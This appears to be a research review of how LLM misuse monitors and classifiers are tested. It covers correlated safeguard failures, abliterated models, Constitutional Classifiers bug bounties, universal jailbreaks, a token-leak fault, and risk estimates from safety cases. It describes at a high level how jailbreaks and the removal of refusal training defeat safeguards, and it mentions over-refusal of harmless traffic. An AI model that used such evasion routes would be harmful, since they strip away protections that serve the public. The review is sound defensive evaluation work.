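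Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how seven safeguards fail when protecting two ordinary chat models, Vicuna-7B, which refuses relatively little, and Llama 2 7B, which refuses readily. The safeguards included a guard model, two activation probes and several simpler filters. They used an automated attack to search for ways past each safeguard, starting from 100 harmful requests.

They argue that earlier discussions mix up three measurements. A tester can attack each safeguard separately and see whether the same *requests* get through, even though the exact prompts differ, send identical *prompts* to two safeguards and see whether both miss them, or attack the complete system. None of these results predicts the others. An earlier version of the paper, which Karne cites as evidence that layers can fail together, made the same mistake. It measured the first quantity and described it as the second.

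With separate attacks on Vicuna, the failures of any two safeguards other than the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. These correlations are not clear evidence of a large shared blind spot, because two runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded this. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and allowing for that difficulty removed 71% of the association between safeguards on Vicuna and 34% on Llama 2.

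This complicates Karne's account but doesn't refute it. He changed only the wording of each request, so differences in difficulty between requests can't explain why monitors do worse at the indirect level. Those differences could explain part of the gap between answered and refused requests within a level.

In the tests with identical prompts on Llama 2, ranking two of the monitors by how much they blocked would put them in the wrong order. One probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts (64%) but added almost nothing, because most of those prompts would have failed anyway. The results with the probe were almost the same as with no safeguard (a correlation of 0.965). A filter that looks for unusual text blocked only 295 of the prompts but changed the results far more (a correlation of 0.52).

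Attacks on the combined safeguards succeeded more often than predicted from the separate tests. With six safeguards around Vicuna, excluding the guard model, the attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with a predicted 47%. With only the best of the six, it succeeded 65% of the time. All seven safeguards together refused 83% of 100 harmless prompts, which was also more than the 60% predicted from their separate refusals. Vicuna alone refused 8%.

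The guard model was by far the strongest safeguard, cutting the attack's success on Vicuna from 74% to 3%. A different kind of attack, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, got past it 19% of the time. Even a good score therefore applies only to the particular combination of monitor, model and attack tested. The study covers only two small, fairly old models, and its results are too uncertain to reliably show moderate differences between pairs of safeguards.

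Layers that work in different ways may share fewer failures. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that pairs of language models checking an AI agent's actions missed the same harmful actions much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. But when a language model was paired with a set of fixed rules, the two failed almost independently.

Karne also tried combining monitors. The best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and at that false positive rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When he limited the pairs to a 1% false positive rate and blocked a request if either monitor flagged it, the best pair missed 163, more than the best single monitor. Averaging the two scores helped only one of the 21 pairs, which missed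 133.

He attributes this to monitors missing the same kinds of request. His figures suggest that the shared false positive budget matters at least as much. Each monitor needs a stricter threshold to keep the pair's combined false positive rate within 1%. Even if their misses had been independent, the best pair would have missed about 149 requests, and no pair missed over 23 more than expected under independence. But these 344 requests are already hard for every monitor, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difficulty the monitors share.

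### Scoring answered requests separately

A test on an abliterated model is still useful, because testers can run the original model on the same requests without the monitor, record which ones it answers, and report the monitor's recall on those separately. Zhang and colleagues' guard-share counts can't replace this step, because they don't show what the model would have done with the blocked requests. Testers don't have to rerun the prompt monitor. At each level of explicitness, Karne's method needed eight replies to each of 647 requests, or 5,176 replies, plus a judge to label them.

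For gpt-oss-safeguard at the direct level, such a report would include the table of 647 requests above. It shows that 43 requests get through while Gemma's refusals work, and that 170 would get through if those refusals failed completely. Which number matters more depends on whether the reader trusts the refusals or expects attackers to defeat them. Publishing only the 74% hides the difference between these two cases.

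Testers may have too few answered requests to report a useful figure. They need about 96 answered requests to estimate recall on them to within 10 percentage points in the least favourable case. The original Falcon model in Palani's test answered 2 of 100 harmful requests, so at that rate testers would have to send about 4,800. For Gemma, they would have to send roughly 875 direct requests or 185 indirect ones. Testers can therefore get a usable sample more efficiently by including requests at several levels of explicitness, provided that they report the results for each level separately, because a pooled figure would mostly reflect how many requests of each kind they included.

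The definition of "answered" matters too. Karne's rule of one compliant reply in eight treats a request that Gemma answers once the same as one it answers every time. A tester could instead weight each request by the share of its replies that comply. If $q_i$ is that share for request $i$, and $f_i$ is 1 when the monitor flags the request and 0 otherwise, weighted recall is

$$R_w = \frac{\sum_i q_i f_i}{\sum_i q_i}$$

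Suppose the monitor misses a request that the model complies with in all eight replies, and flags another that the model complies with in one reply out of eight. Simple recall is 50%, but recall weighted by compliance rate is 11%. The weighted figure better describes what happens when each user tries once, while simple recall is more appropriate if users keep retrying.

Testers of a reply monitor should use the original model's own replies to the requests it answers, since the monitor would receive those replies in the product. They can then run the monitor on the abliterated model's replies to the same requests. If recall is similar on both sets, the abliterated model's replies to the requests the original model refused are probably a reasonable substitute for harmful replies from the original. If recall differs, abliteration has changed the replies in a way that affects the monitor.

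A results table should list flags on refused requests in a separate row, because the same flag can raise a monitor's recall in one test and its false positive rate in another. These flags don't prevent a harmful answer, but a company may still want them so it can notice users who keep trying. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), however, counts conversations in which the model refused as harmless traffic, so a flag on one is a false positive. Two guard models flagged 30% to 36% of one set of these conversations, although they rated the refusals themselves as safe.

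## How do deployed safeguards differ from the test setup?

Most of the tests described so far run a fixed list of requests through a single monitor. A company with a public product faces people who try again when a request fails, and it usually has other safeguards behind the monitor. Anthropic has published detailed results for two generations of such a system, both used with Claude models that had not been abliterated. The system was built to stop the models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

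### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a prototype that people attacked by hand and a later version that faced mostly automated attacks. Both used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the reply as the model wrote it. A helpful-only model wrote most of the classifiers' training examples to fit a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block.

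The prototype protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model with its refusals intact. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and about 183 actively participated. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that draws detailed answers to nearly every question in a field, and could earn up to $15,000. The team estimates that participants spent a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

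The team had a helpful-only model answer the ten target questions with no safeguards, then turned its answers into a checklist for each question. A participant's answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the helpful-only model's average. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When the team required a level of detail similar to the model's, the best participant answered only six questions across all their reports. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product.

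One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The team traced it to a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the reply, and did not count it against the classifiers. A test that only scores stored text would not find this kind of fault. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, says that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak, but doesn't say whether it was the same one.

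To see what each safeguard contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against several setups:

| Setup | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, no classifiers | About 16% |
| Model with refusal training, no classifiers | About 14% |
| Refusal training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped very few of the prompts here, and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. In the invented 100-request example, the model's refusals accounted for most of the blocked requests. The results probably differ because the prompts here came from people trying to beat a system that already had refusal training, who had presumably dropped any approach that the model refused.

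In the first row, even a model with no refusal training gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only 16% of the prompts. The team thinks participants had changed their questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers no longer contained the target information. A tester who uses an abliterated model and counts every prompt that passes the monitor as a harmful answer could therefore overstate the harm about sixfold.

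The later version screened only for content related to chemical weapons. Its classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, protected an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team generated jailbreak attempts automatically and discarded any that failed to produce a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. For kinds of attempts absent from the classifiers' training data, the success rate fell from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals rose by about 19 in 5,000 real conversations (0.38 percentage points), and running costs rose by 23.7%.

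### The two-stage successor

The January 2026 system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. An activation probe reads the model's activations throughout every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two raw scores:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe can raise many false alarms because each one leads to some extra computation, not a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a safeguard normally scores real traffic without blocking it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%. It also describes the 0.05% as a rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including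 any harmful ones.

People then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The paper gives the same measures for three other designs:

| Design | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
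|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last design has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability, and its 95% interval (about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand) includes the oldest design's 0.019. The questions and bounties also changed between campaigns. The cost savings are much better established than the gain in robustness.

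Bounty participants can also miss jailbreaks that more skilled attackers would find. For the third design in the table, participants found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an undefended model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The four designs protected three different models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this hardly affects the comparison, because earlier results suggested that the classifiers, not the model, determine most of a system's robustness. If they are right, we can learn a good deal about classifiers that read text by testing them on a stand-in model. This reasoning does not extend to the probe, because the team trained it on one model's activations.

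### How the differences affect a test score

Testing with a fixed list of prompts tends to overestimate how well a monitor will work, because real users can reword a request and try again. If a monitor blocks 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one through ($1 - 0.95^{50}$). Real attempts aren't independent, and people can learn from the ones that fail. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on automated benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of attacks, and recommend regular testing by people.

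However, attacks that get past safeguards often make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Under two attacks of a kind that had worked against the older classifiers, it scored 32% and 49%. A fixed test may therefore underestimate how many attacks get through and overestimate how useful the resulting answers are.

Bug bounties have their own biases. Sharma and colleagues told participants which of their answers had passed and let them resubmit. A real attacker without expertise could not expect that feedback. Weaknesses in the grading also helped the best reports a lot. Some contained very long answers that covered many checklist items but were much less useful than the helpful-only model's answers. Both factors make the classifiers look weaker than they were. But participants earned money as soon as they reached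 half the detail, so they had little reason to develop a stronger attack.

A monitor's score on single requests can overstate or understate how well it handles long conversations. A user can spread a harmful project over many messages, each of which looks less harmful than the whole, and a monitor that reads each message separately will then do worse than it did in the test. A monitor that reads the whole conversation gets more evidence as it goes on, and needs to flag it only once. But a long harmless conversation gives that monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

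Some harmful projects also need many answers. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing each request, the chance of getting ten particular answers on the first try is one in ten billion. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same method works for every question. Recall on single requests is weak evidence about whether such a jailbreak exists.

Small protected models can make a reply monitor look better than it is. Sharma and colleagues were surprised that their reply classifiers did better on unfamiliar attacks than on familiar ones. They suspect that the unfamiliar attacks made the protected model write worse, and that badly written harmful replies look more suspicious. If so, replies from a one-billion-parameter model like the one Palani used would be easier to catch than replies from a frontier model. A small model may also fail to follow a disguised request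 that a capable model would understand, so an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the monitor.

A safeguard's score can be meaningless if the test set covers different harms from the ones the safeguard is meant to catch. Public test sets mix fraud, malware, harassment and other harms, while Anthropic's chemical-weapons classifiers are meant to ignore a request for help with a bank robbery. On a general test set, they would be scored as missing most of the harmful requests even though they followed their policy exactly. It is more dangerous to assume that a high score on a general set applies to a specific harm. A guard model with 90% recall on such a set may have been tested on only a handful of questions about chemical weapons, so its score is almost no evidence of how well it detects them.

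A narrow policy also concentrates false positives in one group of users. The classifiers that added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on general traffic blocked a further 3.4% of chemistry-related conversations. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from the general knowledge test MMLU and 26% of the much harder ones from GPQA. A threshold set on ordinary conversations can therefore have a low average false positive rate and still make a product much less useful to professional chemists.

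A reply monitor in a live product also has to stop harmful text before the user sees it. Most tests score the complete reply, but a chatbot usually shows its text as it writes. In a check on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, the chemical-weapons system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases users would have seen harmful text before the block. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to about 95.5%. The effect was small here, but it could be much larger for a monitor that waits for longer passages before deciding.

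### Bans, reviewers and rare harm

Testing a filter on its own usually understates how much protection the complete system provides. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical company that suspends and then bans users who repeatedly make suspicious requests. It checks customers' identities so that banned users can't easily return, and people review the worst cases and may report them to the authorities. The company also pays for reported jailbreaks and retrains its models on them every day.

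These measures all depend on precision, the share of flags that are correct, which falls as harmful requests become rarer. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful and a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, precision is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

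This gives 0.9% in the example. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same monitor's flags would be 99% correct. The next table shows how the result changes with the false positive rate, if recall stays at 90%:

| False positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
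| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 840 hours for the first row and 16 for the last. In practice, a stricter threshold would also lower recall, so the later rows are optimistic. Even at a false positive rate of 0.05%, most flags would be wrong.

Companies can make better use of weak flags by counting them per account. Suppose each user sends 20 requests and the company reviews any account with at least three flags. At a 1% false positive rate, only about 0.1% of harmless accounts would be reviewed by chance, while a user whose 20 requests were all harmful would almost certainly be reviewed. But false positives are more common for some users than others. A chemist who asked 20 questions like those in GPQA, with a 26% chance of a flag on each, would have a 92% chance of being reviewed. Before a company bans anyone on this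 basis, it needs to know how false positives are distributed among users, not just the average rate.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A block rate doesn't tell a company whether its product is safe enough to release. Sharma and colleagues sketch one way to connect the two, using an imaginary project in which someone must complete 50 steps in a row. With a helpful-only model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. With the prototype's safeguards, they assume a 60% chance of getting an equally good answer and a 40% chance of getting partial help, which gives a 50% chance of completing the step. The average chance per step is then

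$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Over 50 steps, the safeguards would reduce the chance of success to $(0.77/0.95)^{50}$, or about 1/36,000, of what it would be without them. The paper's simulations give a median reduction of about 100,000-fold. Over five steps, the reduction would be only about 65%. The model treats the steps as independent and allows no retries, although people can often recover from a mistake by asking again. The team presents the model as an illustration, not an estimate.

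Clymer and colleagues work out a fuller version as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They start with a helpful-only version of the assistant, which represents the danger with no safeguards. A red team then tries to get the protected system to answer a set of harmful requests. The company records how many hours each member spends and how many requests they get answered, grading each answer from 0 to 1 against the helpful-only version. The result is a curve showing how much time it takes to evade the safeguards.

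The company tests account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. In the main test, participants keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the company adds a time penalty. A second red team tries to get around the identity checks to determine how large the penalty should be.

The company then asks how many people would still succeed. If $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ the damage from each success, $f(t)$ the distribution of time that people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$, the expected damage is

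$$aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

Safeguards change $p(t)$ by making the same progress take longer. If someone makes $Q$ requests a day and needs an extra time $E(r)$ to get $r$ requests past the safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{with safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{helpful-only}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Suppose 20 people a year attempt something dangerous, 15 of whom give up after 30 days and 5 after 90. Suppose also that evading the safeguards triples the time each request takes, so 30 days of effort brings only 10 days' worth of progress. With invented chances of success, the calculation looks like this:

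| Assistant | Success within 30 days | Success within 90 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | 0.35 |
| Helpful-only | 10% | 20% | 2.50 |
| With safeguards | 2% | 10% | 0.80 |

The assistant adds 2.15 successes a year without safeguards and 0.45 with them, on top of the 0.35 that would happen anyway. If someone published a universal jailbreak that took ten days to learn, the 30-day group would have 20 days of unrestricted use and the 90-day group would have 80, and most of the protection would disappear.

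A monitor's recall on an abliterated model doesn't give the curve $E(r)$ that this method needs. Two monitors could each block 90% of a fixed list, yet one could take an hour to defeat and the other a month. An outside team could still use the abliterated model in place of the helpful-only baseline, as long as abliteration left its knowledge intact.

The safety case continues after release, because new jailbreaks keep appearing. The hypothetical company keeps its red team working and promises to fix a dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow for harms that someone could cause within days or with a handful of answers. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many from expert judgement.

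### Open weights and the missing monitor

The safety case also depends on the safeguards staying in place. Clymer and colleagues support this by observing that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That is false for an open-weight model, because people who run a private copy can leave the monitor out. They don't need a jailbreak, and improving the monitor's recall doesn't affect them. The safety case covers only assistants that a company hosts. It doesn't address other arguments for releasing a model, such as the claim that it will help society defend itself.

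Copies of open-weight models with refusals removed are easy to find. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), one large hosting site lists more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

A July 2026 pilot by Tech Against Terrorism gives some idea of how such copies behave. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism, each sent once with no follow-up or jailbreak. Two of the models, public builds whose makers had removed the safety training, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. If every model received about the same number of prompts, each figure is based on roughly 90 responses, so the first could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 94%.

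The other results show that removing refusals was often unnecessary. Across all 27 models, only 57% of responses were full refusals, and about a third gave more help than an ordinary web search. Compliance was 17% when requests stated a harmful purpose and 42% when they stated a research purpose, with the same technical content. In another 15% of responses, the model warned about the danger and then answered. Feng and colleagues found that guard models can misclassify such mixed replies, so it would be useful to add them to monitor tests.

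The pilot tested whether models would help with misuse, not whether a monitor could stop them. Four of the 27 models were closed, so any refusal from them could have come from the model or from a filter around it. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has identified.

### When the test setup is the product

Some businesses now sell access to abliterated models, sometimes with an optional monitor. In September 2026, the Palo Alto startup Abliteration launched a service based on a recent Chinese open-weight model. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that customers can use it in a browser or connect it to their own software, and that a moderation layer lets them set their own limits. The company also has some fixed limits. In Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*,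 it says its models will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

The company mainly argues that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do. Security teams want to simulate attacks and test AI agents against harmful behaviour, and ordinary models refuse much of this work. There is real demand for models that refuse less. Gizmodo notes that many customers complained when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology after its release in June.

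Abliteration may not be the best way to meet that demand. Some security firms told reporters that they prefer to fine-tune existing models, and in Isaac and Gervais's experiments, fine-tuning helped with security tasks far more than removing a refusal direction did. The company also says that its edit leaves the model's other abilities unchanged. Young's results on other models suggest that this is often nearly true on average, though some edits caused large drops on particular tests.

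Critics object mainly to the lack of control over who uses the service. AI safety expert Andrew Yoon compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them to cause harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it "alarming" that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities without regulation. The US government's voluntary checks on new models exempt open-source ones. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, expects a grey market in similar services.

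The model in this kind of product seldom refuses, so a test on an abliterated model nearly matches deployment, but only for customers who switch the monitor on. If those customers send 30% of the harmful requests and the monitor catches 90% of those, the service as a whole stops 27% of harmful requests.

An optional monitor makes the most sense when a customer is building a product for other people and wants to limit what those users can do. It offers little protection against a customer who makes harmful requests. According to SC Media, the company is working on ways to prevent violence but does not yet have robust identity checks, so a customer who lost an account for misuse might be able to open another.
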